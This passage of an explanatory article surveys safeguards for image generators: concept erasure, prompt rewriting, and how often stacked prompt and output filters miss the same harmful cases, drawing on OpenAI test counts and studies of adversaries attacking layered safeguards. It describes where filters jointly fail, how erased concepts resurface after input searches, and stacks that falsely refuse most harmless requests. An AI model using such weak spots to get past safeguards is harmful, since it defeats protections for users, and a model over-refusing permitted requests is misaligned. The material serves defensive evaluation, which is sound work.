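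The subspaces for different unsafe categories also overlapped very little. On a scale where 1 means identical, pairs of unsafe categories averaged 0.028, compared with 0.021 for unrelated harmless categories and 0.076 for groups of dog breeds, which are related. A subspace built from six unsafe categories covered the seventh much less well than it covered those six, and adding more directions did not close the gap.

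#### What else lies in those directions

Removing more directions also removes more harmless meaning. Park and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which draws a flat boundary through the embedding space, to separate unsafe terms from ordinary ones. It detected 94.5% of unsafe terms that were not in its training data. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary terms, but 27.0% of permitted terms with related meanings, such as "boxing", "surgery" and "war memorial".

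The researchers then projected terms away from the pooled unsafe subspace and measured how far their embeddings moved and how many of their nearest neighbours they kept. Unsafe terms changed most, as intended, followed by the related permitted terms. Removing more directions increased the damage and eventually affected ordinary terms as well. Two other text encoders showed similar patterns.

A small subspace misses many kinds of harm, while one large enough to cover them distorts requests about medicine, sport and history. The 27.0% figure comes from isolated terms and one simple classifier, so it is not a false refusal rate for any product, but it suggests which users a broad correction would harm most.

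#### A correction for each prompt

Park and colleagues' alternative, CALM, uses pairs of unsafe and permitted terms, such as "insult" and "comment". It works as follows:

1. It checks whether the prompt is closer to the unsafe or the permitted term in each pair, and selects up to three categories in which the unsafe side is closer. If there are none, it changes nothing.
2. For each selected category, it finds the average direction *q* from the permitted terms to the unsafe ones.
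3. It moves only the tokens on the unsafe side of a boundary, by the shortest distance that brings them to the safe side. With one category, *h*′ = *h* − max(0, *q* · *h* + *m*)*q*, where *m* is a small safety margin.
4. During the first 30% of denoising steps, it also removes the part of the prompt's influence that points towards the unsafe terms.

On three sets of prompts designed to get past safeguards, plain Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity for 80% to 96% of prompts. SAFREE reduced this to between 28% and 60%, and CALM to between 8% and 18%. On everyday captions, CALM's pictures matched the text almost as well as the unprotected generator's. CALM took 7.7 seconds to generate a picture, compared with 5.5 without protection. Across all seven categories of unsafe content, it reduced the average unsafe rate from 37.8% to 15.9%.

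A smaller experiment, with only 30 prompts in each of three trials, supports the explanation for the improvement. With one global projection for every prompt, 45.6% of attempts still produced nudity, compared with 6.7% for the full CALM method. The evidence that CALM protects permitted requests close to the boundary is also weaker, consisting mainly of embedding measurements and example pictures. Park and colleagues describe CALM as one layer of protection rather than a complete defence.

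### Adding to the prompt or rewriting it

A soft prompt is a short sequence of learned embeddings that the system adds to the user's prompt. The embeddings need not correspond to real words. Training adjusts them until they steer unsafe requests towards safe pictures, while the generator stays the same. PromptGuard, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses this approach.

Learning a soft prompt usually takes many matched pictures and captions. *PromptSafe* (2025) uses text instead. A language model rewrites sexual, violent, political and disturbing prompts, and the researchers keep a rewrite only if it stays close to the original meaning and produces a safe picture. This left 572 pairs of original and rewritten prompts. Because text is easy to produce, a developer can cover a new kind of harm without first collecting pictures of it.

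A language model can also rewrite the user's request directly, as OpenAI's thinking mode does, which changes what is left for later filters to catch. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents one such system, VALOR. It first checks the prompt against a word list and compares its embedding with those of unsafe phrases. It also looks for unsuitable combinations of acts and places, and for prohibitions, because generators handle negation badly and can draw the very thing a prompt says is forbidden.

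If any check finds a problem, a language model rewrites the prompt under instructions for that type of problem. VALOR then checks the picture and, if it is still unsafe, adds words asking for a safe, respectful illustration and tries again. Rewriting added between about 0.6 and 2.5 seconds per prompt. The choice of language model affected the results, and with the smallest of the four tested, VALOR missed up to a third of the problem prompts in a test of ambiguous intentions.

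VALOR's checks matter mostly for permitted requests. In one test, full VALOR produced 96.8% safe pictures and flagged 6.5% of permitted prompts. Rewriting every prompt produced 97.3% safe pictures but altered every permitted prompt. A count of refusals would not include these users, because they would still get a picture, though perhaps not the one they asked for.

### How the older methods perform now

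On easy tests, most of these methods score about the same. Zhao and colleagues used sexual prompts from I2P, a collection of real users' requests that often lead to inappropriate pictures. With plain Stable Diffusion 1.4, 67.9% of the pictures were safe. ESD, SAFREE, the strongest setting of SLD, and RECE (which repeats UCE's type of edit to catch remaining traces) all scored between 90.7% and 92.9%, and VALOR scored 92.7%.

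The differences are larger for prompts designed to get past safeguards. The table combines results from *DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) and *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). Both teams used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted pictures with nudity, but their prompt sets differed. The last column is Yousaf and colleagues' measure of how accurately the generator follows harmless prompts.

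| Method | Unsafe, Zhang and colleagues (%) | Unsafe, Yousaf and colleagues (%) | Accuracy on harmless prompts (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 67.1 | 67.6 | 76.3 |
| SLD | 40.7 | 59.8 | 73.9 |
| SAFREE | 28.3 | – | – |
| RECE | 12.7 | 18.1 | 74.8 |
| ESD | 11.7 | – | – |
| Safe-CLIP | – | 38.1 | 60.1 |
| DES | – | 1.0 | 71.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | – | 0.4 | 63.1 |
| SAGE | – | 1.2 | 75.4 |

Zhang and colleagues used SLD's strongest setting, which may explain part of the gap between the two SLD results. Averages also hide poor results on particular prompt sets. RECE let through 3.2% of one set and 32.0% of another. The tests left out the prompt and output filters that a product would add, so these figures don't measure how often a complete system would fail.

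DES, AdvUnlearn and SAGE all retrain the text encoder. DES and AdvUnlearn almost eliminated nudity, but Yousaf and colleagues found a drawback that had mostly been overlooked. Researchers usually measure quality with FID, which measures how closely a set of pictures resembles real ones, and CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt overall. A picture with two vases instead of three can score well on both. Yousaf and colleagues instead used TIFA, which uses questions about each picture to check details such as the number and colour of objects.

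DES scored slightly better than the original generator on FID, but its TIFA accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.6%, with a 13-point drop on prompts about food. The researchers traced the loss to the text encoder. Safety training had moved the embeddings of harmless prompts closer together and changed which ones were neighbours, so "three golden retrievers" could end up near "cat". Their own method, SAGE, trains DES with added penalties for both changes, and recovered most of the lost accuracy while keeping unsafe output at 1.2%.

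This also weakens Friedrich and colleagues' finding that filtering the training data did not measurably reduce quality. They measured quality with FID, CLIPScore and a model of human preferences, which could have missed the same kind of damage.

### Why erasure may not carry over to newer generators

Researchers developed most of these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, but newer generators still need them. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open-weight generators released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the share of unsafe output rose by about 6 percentage points a year. The increase was steepest for hate and self-harm, while the share for nudity stayed flat.

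*Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar, 2026) tests several erasure methods on FLUX.1, a newer generator from Black Forest Labs. Without erasure, 56.3% of pictures from I2P prompts contained nudity. UCE reduced this only to 53.8%, and ESD raised it to 59.4%. Even EraseAnything, a method designed for this type of generator, reduced it only to 54.9%.

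Azam and colleagues' own method reduced nudity to 39.6%. It uses the generator's attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the picture responds to each word and to the other parts. A classifier trained in advance recognises patterns in these maps that tend to precede unsafe pictures. At every denoising step, the method shifts attention away from those patterns while keeping the maps close to the originals.

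The test was unusually hard, however, because the researchers had added an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to make FLUX.1 produce explicit pictures. The results therefore show how well erasure works when someone is trying to defeat it, which matters for downloadable models, but they may understate how well it works on FLUX.1 without the adapter.

There are good technical reasons to expect trouble even without an adapter:

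- **The network is different.** Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture's representation and expands it again. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 use transformers, which process text and picture together as one sequence, as *EraseAnything++* (2026) describes.
- **The words enter differently.** The newer generators have no separate cross-attention layers for ESD-x or UCE to edit. They also use a second text encoder, T5, alongside CLIP, according to *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026).
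- **The prediction is different.** ESD's formula uses estimates of noise. FLUX.1 uses flow matching, which predicts a velocity, meaning the direction and speed at which the picture should change at each moment.

Researchers can adapt the old methods to the new network, but they have to decide which parts to edit and how strongly. *GEM* (2026) notes that good settings for ESD on FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 are less established. It leaves out two other popular methods because the methods or their code did not work on the newer generators. A poor result for ESD on FLUX.1 may therefore reflect the adaptation as much as the original idea.

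Some erasure does carry over to FLUX.1. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* reports that UCE and a related method removed objects such as cassette players from the model. Objects may be easier to erase than nudity, which can appear in many kinds of scene. Other work, such as *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), starts from the new design. It compares the velocities that FLUX.1 predicts for an unwanted concept and a safe substitute, then uses the difference to steer image generation without retraining the model.

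Prompt-level methods can have the same difficulty. On one set of prompts, SAFREE reduced nudity from 79.7% to 27.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only from 73.4% to 72.2% on FLUX.1. CALM had the best FLUX.1 result in Park and colleagues' comparison, but it reduced nudity only to 43.0%, compared with 7.6% on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Suppressing a concept and removing it

If an edited generator no longer draws a church when prompted for one, it may have lost the ability to draw churches, or it may still be able to draw them but no longer do so in response to the word "church". The difference matters most for downloadable models, because their users can keep trying other ways to produce the image.

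In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) compared erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They first asked for each erased concept by name, then searched for other inputs that might bring it back. They used a classifier to check whether the concept had appeared. Besides UCE and ESD, the table includes gradient ascent, which trains the generator to generate the concept badly, and STEREO, which looks for inputs that bring the concept back and trains the generator against them.

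| Method | Concept appears when named (%) | Concept appears after a search (%) | Unrelated concepts drawn correctly (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

The concept remained in most cases after UCE and ESD-x, although both methods look almost perfect in the first column. They mainly suppress the concept by redirecting the prompt. Gradient ascent comes closer to removing it but damages unrelated concepts much more. ESD-u falls in between.

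In another test, the original generator ran the first 5 of 50 denoising steps, and each edited generator finished the picture. The erased concept appeared in 42.7% of the finished pictures with UCE, 3.2% with STEREO and 1.1% with gradient ascent. STEREO's rate rose to 21.2% when the original generator ran the first 10 steps.

Lu and colleagues did not test erasure of nudity or violence, so the exact rates may not apply to harmful content. They found that no single test could show that a concept had been removed. In some cases, adding random noise during generation brought back a concept that the searches had failed to find, even after erasure with gradient ascent or STEREO.

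## How much do two layers stop together?

Suppose a prompt filter and an output filter each miss 10% of harmful cases. If their misses are unrelated, both filters miss the same case only 1% of the time (10% of 10%). If they miss exactly the same cases, they still miss 10% together, and the second filter adds only running costs and false refusals. A developer cannot tell which situation applies from the two 10% figures alone.

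The gap between independent and correlated failure rates widens as layers are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if the failures are perfectly correlated, which makes nine of the safeguards useless.

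Defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection, can fail when a single event defeats many layers at once. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1961 accident over North Carolina, in which a B-52 bomber broke up in the air and released two nuclear bombs. One of them, which had four safety mechanisms, began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one mechanism and the break-up disabled two more, so only a low-voltage switch prevented an explosion. Multiplying the failure rates of the four mechanisms would have badly underestimated the danger, because the same accident defeated three of them.

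### The formula for joint misses

When two layers face the same cases, the share that both miss is

joint misses = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of cases that the first and second layers miss, each equal to one minus that layer's recall. The correlation ρ between their misses is zero if the misses are independent, positive if the layers tend to miss the same cases, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The square root, which converts ρ into a share of cases, is the product of the two layers' standard deviations when a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0.

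The first term, *p*₁*p*₂, is the prediction from independence, and the second corrects it. The formula is exact because it only rearranges the definition of correlation. For two layers that each miss 10%, it gives:

| Correlation (ρ) | Missed by both |
|---:|---:|
| −0.11 | 0% |
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which many researchers would call weak, nearly doubles the joint misses. The second layer still helps at a correlation of 0.5, where it cuts the misses from 10% to 5.5%.

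The correlation can reach 1 only if both layers miss the same share of cases. Otherwise, the weaker layer must miss some cases that the stronger one catches. A correlation of 0.5 can therefore be close to the maximum for one pair of layers and well below it for another.

### Two layers in ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI's April 2026 test of Images 2.0 provides the counts needed to apply the formula to a real product. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures in every category it tracks, such as violence and sexual content. The generator made 3,112 pictures from these prompts in the faster "instant" mode. A model set to reason at length judged each picture ten times, and by consensus of those judgements, 685 pictures broke the policy.

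OpenAI then measured each filter separately on all 685 cases. The output filter caught 598 (87.3%), the prompt filter caught 529 (77.2%), and at least one of them caught 658 (96.1%). The other entries in this table follow from those totals:

| | Prompt filter catches | Prompt filter misses | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Output filter catches | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Output filter misses | 60 | 27 | 87 |
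| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

The output filter missed 87 of 685 cases (12.7%), and the prompt filter missed 156 (22.8%). If those misses were independent, about 20 cases (2.9%) would get past both filters, but 27 did.

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, give a formula for calculating the correlation directly from such a table:

ρ = (469 × 27 − 129 × 60) / √(598 × 87 × 529 × 156) ≈ 0.08

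With these miss rates, the highest possible correlation is about 0.70, so the two filters were much closer to independence than to complete overlap. The excess of seven pictures may be due to chance. Under a chi-squared test, independent filters would show a departure this large about 5% to 7% of the time, depending on the version of the test.

The overlap also shows up in the prompt filter's recall, which was 78% on cases the output filter caught but only 69% on cases the output filter missed. A developer who applied the prompt filter's overall recall of 77% to the output filter's 87 misses would expect it to catch 67 of them, but it caught only 60.

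These results are good evidence that the two filters complemented each other on this set of prompts. They are much weaker evidence of how well the filters would stop a person who changes the request after each refusal. OpenAI chose a broad mix of prompts, and the correlation is an average over that mix. Someone who finds one kind of request that both filters miss can keep making similar requests, and their joint miss rate could be far above 3.9%.

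Repeated requests raise the chance of getting a forbidden picture, even if the person learns nothing from earlier attempts. The residual failure rate on this test was 0.9%, or 27 missed pictures out of 3,112 generated. A person who made 100 requests chosen at random from a similar mix would have about a 58% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture, if the outcomes were independent and no one suspended the account first.

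The share of violations that the two filters catch together also depends on the generator. In thinking mode, the generator turned many of the same prompts into harmless pictures, and the filters together caught only 87.5% of the remaining violations.

### Why hard cases make layers fail together

Two filters built by different teams, using different methods and examining different material, can still tend to miss the same cases. This happens when some cases are harder than others for both filters. In the invented example below, each filter misses 10% of forbidden requests overall, and within each type of request the two filters' misses are independent.

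| Type of request | Share of requests | Missed by each filter | Missed by both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 80% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Subtle | 20% | 30% | 9% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 2% |

In this example, 2% of all requests get past both filters, twice the 1% expected if the filters' misses were independent. When one filter misses a request, the chance that the request is subtle rises from 20% to 60%, so the chance that the other filter also misses it doubles from 10% to 20%. The correlation is 0.11, a little higher than in OpenAI's test. Fairly modest differences in how hard requests are to catch could therefore explain all of the correlation OpenAI measured.

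Software engineers worked out this argument in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical programs reliable by having separate teams write several versions. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, review the theory. In a model by Eckhardt and Lee, θ(*x*) is the difficulty of an input *x*, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen version of the program fails on it. Two versions written independently fail independently on any one input, so both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

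joint failures = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the result for independent failures. The variance measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and is never negative. In this model, separately written versions fail independently overall only if every input is equally difficult.

Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which 99% of inputs are easy for every version and the rest are hard to varying degrees. A single version fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.0034% of inputs, but in the example they both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as often. The second version still helps, but much less than it would if failures were independent.

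John Knight and Nancy Leveson found the same pattern in a large experiment. They ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases each, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three versions that took the majority answer were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions. But some groups were less reliable than the best single versions, so the average did not reliably predict how well a particular group would do.

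#### When different methods help

The picture improves if the layers find different cases difficult. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions written by different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

joint failures = (average θ_A)(average θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if both layers tend to miss the same inputs, and negative if the inputs one tends to miss are easy for the other to catch. When it is negative, the two layers together stop more than they would if their failures were independent.

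This is plausible in image systems because the prompt filter and the output filter examine different things. Suppose half of the forbidden requests state a harmful purpose openly but produce ordinary-looking pictures, like the poster mocking a coworker. The prompt filter misses 2% of them and the output filter misses 18%. The other half use mild words but produce visibly harmful pictures, and the miss rates are reversed. Each filter again misses 10% overall, but together they miss only 0.36%.

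Other requests are hard for both filters. If the words are mild, the picture looks ordinary, and the harm depends on who will receive it, both filters have little evidence of harm to detect. The small positive correlation in OpenAI's test suggests that shared difficulty slightly outweighed any tendency for one filter to catch what the other missed, unless the correlation was due to chance.

Differences between categories can have the same effect. In the tests of Images 2.5, for example, the filters did much better on sexual content than on wrongdoing. If both filters are weaker on wrongdoing, their misses will correlate in the pooled results even if they are independent within each category. Littlewood and colleagues split the correction into one part for differences between categories and another for overlap within them. A developer with joint counts for each category could separate the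 two and use the result to decide what to fix. Better coverage of the weak category would help if the overlap comes from differences between categories, while overlap within a category calls for a check that uses different evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argued that some basic insights from the theory of accidental software faults also apply to security. The variance formula needs only a set of cases and the chance of failure on each. In ordinary reliability work, the mix of cases is fixed, even if nobody knows exactly what it is, but an adversary trying to get past a filter can change the mix and will tend to move it towards the cases that are hard for every layer.

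### Same goal, same input or whole stack

The adversary's freedom to adapt also makes it harder to define what "failing together" means. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **Same goal.** An adversary tackles each safeguard separately, with prompts adapted to it. Do the same harmful goals succeed against both?
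- **Same input.** Both safeguards receive an identical prompt. Do both miss it? The formula for joint misses applies here.
- **Whole stack.** The adversary faces all the safeguards at once, assembled as they would be in a product. How often does a harmful request succeed?

Even if two safeguards each fail on every goal, each may still catch every prompt that gets past the other, so results for the same goal do not show whether both miss the same prompt. Neither goal-level nor prompt-level results predict how the whole stack will perform. A prompt that gets past every safeguard at once may be much harder to find than one that gets past a single safeguard, which favours the stack. But some safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, so later ones may receive different input from when they were tested alone. Attackers can also adapt to the combination.

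Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three on language models, not image systems, so their percentages do not describe any image product. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight chat model that is fairly easy to misuse, and later repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily. One safeguard was a guard model, a separate language model trained to classify prompts and replies under a safety policy. The others included text filters, classifiers that examined the chat model's internal activity, and an added instruction that encouraged refusals. An automated adversary pursued 100 harmful goals against each safeguard, in three independent runs.

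#### Failing on the same goals

Leaving out the guard model, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, but these figures are weak evidence that the safeguards share serious weaknesses. When the researchers ran the same adversary repeatedly against Vicuna with no safeguards, the successes in one run correlated with those in another at 0.62 on average. No pair of safeguards exceeded that level by more than 0.026, which is well within the measurement uncertainty.

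Much of the correlation arose because some goals were easier to achieve than others. Adjusting for how easily each goal succeeded against the unprotected model reduced the average correlation between safeguards from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. On Llama-2, the same adjustment removed only 34%. The effect of uneven difficulty therefore depends on the model as well as on the safeguards.

#### Missing the same prompts

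For the same-input test, the researchers gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts from the adversary. The guard model blocked 786 of them. Two other safeguards blocked none, and their failures had a correlation of exactly 1. This was because neither had any effect on these prompts, so both reproduced the results of the unprotected model, not because they shared a subtle blind spot.

The number of prompts a safeguard blocks can also overstate its effect. On Llama-2, one safeguard blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, yet its pattern of successes and failures was almost the same as with no safeguard (correlation 0.965). Most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend running the same prompts on the unprotected model for comparison.

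OpenAI's test avoids this problem because it counted only harmful pictures, so a prompt filter gets no credit for blocking a request that would have led to a harmless picture. Of the three quantities, OpenAI's joint misses are the same-input kind. Both filters only block, and neither changes what the other checks, so the combined figure should hold for those prompts and pictures in the deployed system. It does not measure what happens when an adversary works against the whole system.

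#### Attacking the assembled stack

The guard model provided most of the protection, so the researchers also tested the other six safeguards without it. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded on Vicuna and two predictions of that rate from separate tests. The 14% is the product of the six published success rates.

| Six safeguards without the guard model | Harmful requests that succeed |
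|---|---:|
| Prediction: multiply the six separate rates | 14% |
| Prediction: count goals that succeeded against every safeguard separately | 47% |
| Measured on the assembled stack | 57% |
| Best single safeguard | 65% |
| No safeguard | 74% |

Multiplication gives badly wrong estimates partly because it counts safeguards that do nothing as effective. The unprotected model already refuses or fails to answer about a quarter of the requests, so a useless safeguard appears to stop a quarter too. Multiplication then counts those same requests again for each safeguard added.

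Basing the prediction on the goals that succeeded against every safeguard avoids that mistake, but the assembled stack still did worse than predicted. On Llama-2, harmful requests succeeded against the six-safeguard stack 6.3% of the time, compared with a prediction of 1.3%. All four pairs of safeguards that the researchers tested in the same way also did worse than predicted, and none clearly improved on the better safeguard in the pair.

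Adding the guard model to the other six safeguards reduced successes on Vicuna to 2.3%, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone, a difference that could be due to chance. But the other six safeguards clearly increased false refusals. On 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones, the guard model alone produced 26 false refusals and the full stack produced 83. Combining the results of the separate tests would have predicted 60. The system had answered the other 23 requests with any one safeguard in place, but refused them with all seven. The full stack also refused 398 of a second set of 400 harmless requests.

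The guard model's result also depended on the adversary. It let 19% of harmful requests succeed, instead of 3%, against another automated adversary that worked differently and made about a thirtieth as many attempts. The other safeguards looked stronger against this adversary, probably because it made so few attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a correlation or success rate describes a particular combination of safeguards, adversary and model.

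The study is limited to two small and fairly old language models, single-turn requests, and two kinds of adversary. An automated grader labelled most of the replies, and one of the researchers checked the hardest cases. The method also works poorly for safeguards that almost never fail, because there are too few failures to show whether they coincide with those of other safeguards. Image developers will have the same difficulty as their filters improve. OpenAI, for example, needed thousands of adversarial prompts to find 27 joint misses.

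### Choosing a layer for the failures it does not share

If failures overlap, the best layer to add may not be the one with the highest recall. Suppose that an existing filter misses 10% of harmful pictures and a developer has two candidates for a second filter:

| Candidate | Misses overall | Misses among cases the first filter misses | Missed by both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Similar to the existing filter | 5% | 40% | 4% |
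| Different from the existing filter | 20% | 20% | 2% |

The different filter is four times as likely to miss a harmful picture, but adding it leaves half as many harmful pictures that both layers miss. Dung and Mai argue more generally about methods for keeping powerful AI systems safe. They think a technique whose failures have little correlation with the others' is disproportionately valuable, and that researchers should often prefer it to a more reliable technique that shares the others' weaknesses.

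Dung and Mai compared seven techniques by asking which of seven conditions could make each one fail. Three techniques that build on the standard way of training language models could fail under nearly the same conditions. The comparison, which they call exploratory, was theoretical and did not cover image filters, but the same question is useful for image systems. Two classifiers trained on the same labelled pictures may inherit the same labelling mistakes. OpenAI uses one safety reasoning model for both input and output checks, so an error in how that model interprets the policy could affect both.

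However, Littlewood and colleagues point out that a second method can be very different from the first but so unreliable that two versions made by the better method would be more effective. In the example above, the different filter stops being the better choice if it misses more than 40% of the cases that get past the existing one.

A developer also can't rely on a general score for how different the layers are. Kuncheva and Whitaker compared ten such scores, including the correlation, using 14,700 groups of three classifiers that classified breast tumours as malignant or benign. The scores poorly predicted how much a group's majority vote would improve on its best classifier. The strongest correlation between any score and that improvement was 0.38.

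That result does not transfer directly to image systems, where any one filter can usually block a picture without a vote. But the pair of filters with the lower correlation can still miss more harmful pictures. Two filters that each miss half of all harmful pictures independently have a correlation of zero, and together they miss 25%. Two that each miss 2%, with a correlation of 0.5, together miss about 1%. Kuncheva and Whitaker call the share of cases that both members of a pair get wrong the double-fault measure. When either filter can block a picture, this is the joint miss rate, which a developer can measure by running both filters on the same harmful pictures.

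## What happens to the other layers when one is changed or added?

Retraining the generator can change the filters' recall even if the developer leaves the filters alone, because they then have different pictures to judge.

### A milder generator leaves harder cases

The effect was large when OpenAI tested Images 2.0. It ran the same adversarial prompts in instant mode and in thinking mode, and it had trained thinking mode to turn forbidden requests into safe ones.

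| | Instant | Thinking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Harmful pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Output filter's recall | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Prompt filter's recall | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Harmful pictures that both filters missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe outcomes (harmless picture, or a filter caught it) | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Thinking mode drew harmful pictures less than a third as often, but the filters missed more than three times as large a share of them. The two changes almost cancelled out, because

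residual failure rate = share of pictures that are harmful × share of those that both filters miss

This gives 22.0% × 3.9% = 0.87% for instant mode and 6.7% × 12.5% = 0.84% for thinking mode, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A developer who assumed the filters would still miss 3.9% would have predicted 0.26% for thinking mode.

The number of harmful pictures per 10,000 fell from about 2,200 to 670. Nearly all of this improvement was in pictures that the filters could already stop. The number they caught fell by about 1,530, while the number they missed fell by only 3.

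The filters' recall probably fell because thinking mode removed the easy cases. If a request names something forbidden, both the thinking model and the prompt filter can recognise it from the words. Once the model has made those requests safe, the remaining harmful pictures come mostly from requests with less explicit wording. That would explain why the prompt filter's recall fell by 29 percentage points and the output filter's by only 10. Thinking mode can also search the web, so some of the harmful content may have come from outside the user's prompt. OpenAI attributes the smaller number of harmful pictures to its training but does not explain the fall in recall.

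The joint miss rate rose in thinking mode because each filter became less effective on its own, not because their misses became more correlated. Calculated from the published counts, the correlation between their misses was about 0.08 in instant mode and 0.02 in thinking mode. If the misses in thinking mode had been independent, the filters would have missed 56 of the 464 pictures together, and they missed 58.

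Thinking mode produced so few harmful pictures at first that OpenAI ran the same prompts again, for an average of more than two pictures per prompt. A single prompt could therefore contribute several similar pictures, and filters that miss one will probably miss the others. This makes the 12.5% figure less certain than a sample of 464 suggests, but not clearly too high or too low. The repetition is unlikely to explain the whole change, because even if the 464 pictures amounted to only 150 independent cases, chance would rarely produce a 29-point fall in the prompt filter's recall.

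### What each layer is worth depends on the others

OpenAI's counts also show how many harmful pictures would have reached users with either filter switched off.

| Filters in use | Instant: harmful pictures shown | Thinking: harmful pictures shown |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Prompt filter only | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Output filter only | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Both | 0.87% | 0.84% |

How much the prompt filter helps depends on the rest of the system. In instant mode, adding it to an unprotected generator prevents 17 harmful pictures per 100. Adding it to a system that already has the output filter prevents about 2 per 100, and fewer than 1 in thinking mode.

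Thinking mode adds almost no protection while both filters work, but with both switched off, instant mode would show more than three times as many harmful pictures as thinking mode. Thinking mode also gives more people a picture instead of a refusal, which is an advantage if the safer version is close to what they wanted.

### Where the filters do most of the work

Which layer matters most also varies by subject. OpenAI compared both Images 2.5 generators, Sunburst (S in the table) and Flare (F), with Images 2.0 on the same adversarial prompts. Each total leaves out the prompts that the system blocked.

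| Category | Safe picture, 2.0 (%) | Safe, S (%) | Safe, F (%) | Harmful picture shown, 2.0 (%) | Harmful, S (%) | Harmful, F (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual | 10.4 | 10.4 | 14.5 | 2.07 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| Abuse | 75.4 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 2.54 | 1.69 | 2.54 |
| Other | 72.3 | 74.5 | 77.9 | 2.08 | 1.64 | 1.53 |
| Self-harm | 76.2 | 76.6 | 78.9 | 1.51 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Violence and gore | 81.6 | 83.1 | 85.9 | 1.93 | 0.64 | 1.93 |
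| Extremism | 76.9 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 2.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wrongdoing | 87.8 | 86.9 | 87.3 | 2.45 | 2.86 | 3.27 |
| Hate | 82.7 | 87.7 | 89.5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Political | 89.4 | 90.4 | 90.8 | 1.06 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| All | 75.2 | 77.0 | 79.4 | 1.64 | 1.09 | 1.41 |

With Sunburst, the system blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts and produced a safe picture for 10.4%. It blocked 9.2% of the political prompts and produced a safe picture for 90.4%. Users rarely see a harmful picture in either category, but the protection for sexual content comes almost entirely from blocking.

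Suppose a fault let through one in ten of the requests the system now blocks, and all of them produced harmful pictures. The residual failure rate would rise from 0.5% to 9.4% for sexual prompts, but only from 0.35% to 1.3% for political ones. With no blocking at all, the rates could reach 89.6% and 9.6% respectively.

Those are upper limits. If the prompt filter stops a request, nobody learns what the generator would have drawn, and some of the blocked sexual prompts might have led to harmless pictures. The 10.4% therefore doesn't measure how safe the generator is alone. The figure for political prompts is also hard to interpret. A safe picture may result from safety alignment, or the prompt may simply have failed to produce anything the policy forbids. OpenAI does not separate these explanations or say how many blocks came from each filter.

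If a new generator had weaker alignment and followed political requests more literally, the filters would face more harmful pictures. Many of the extra ones might be easy to catch, as they were in instant mode, so the weaker alignment might be hard to notice while the filters worked.

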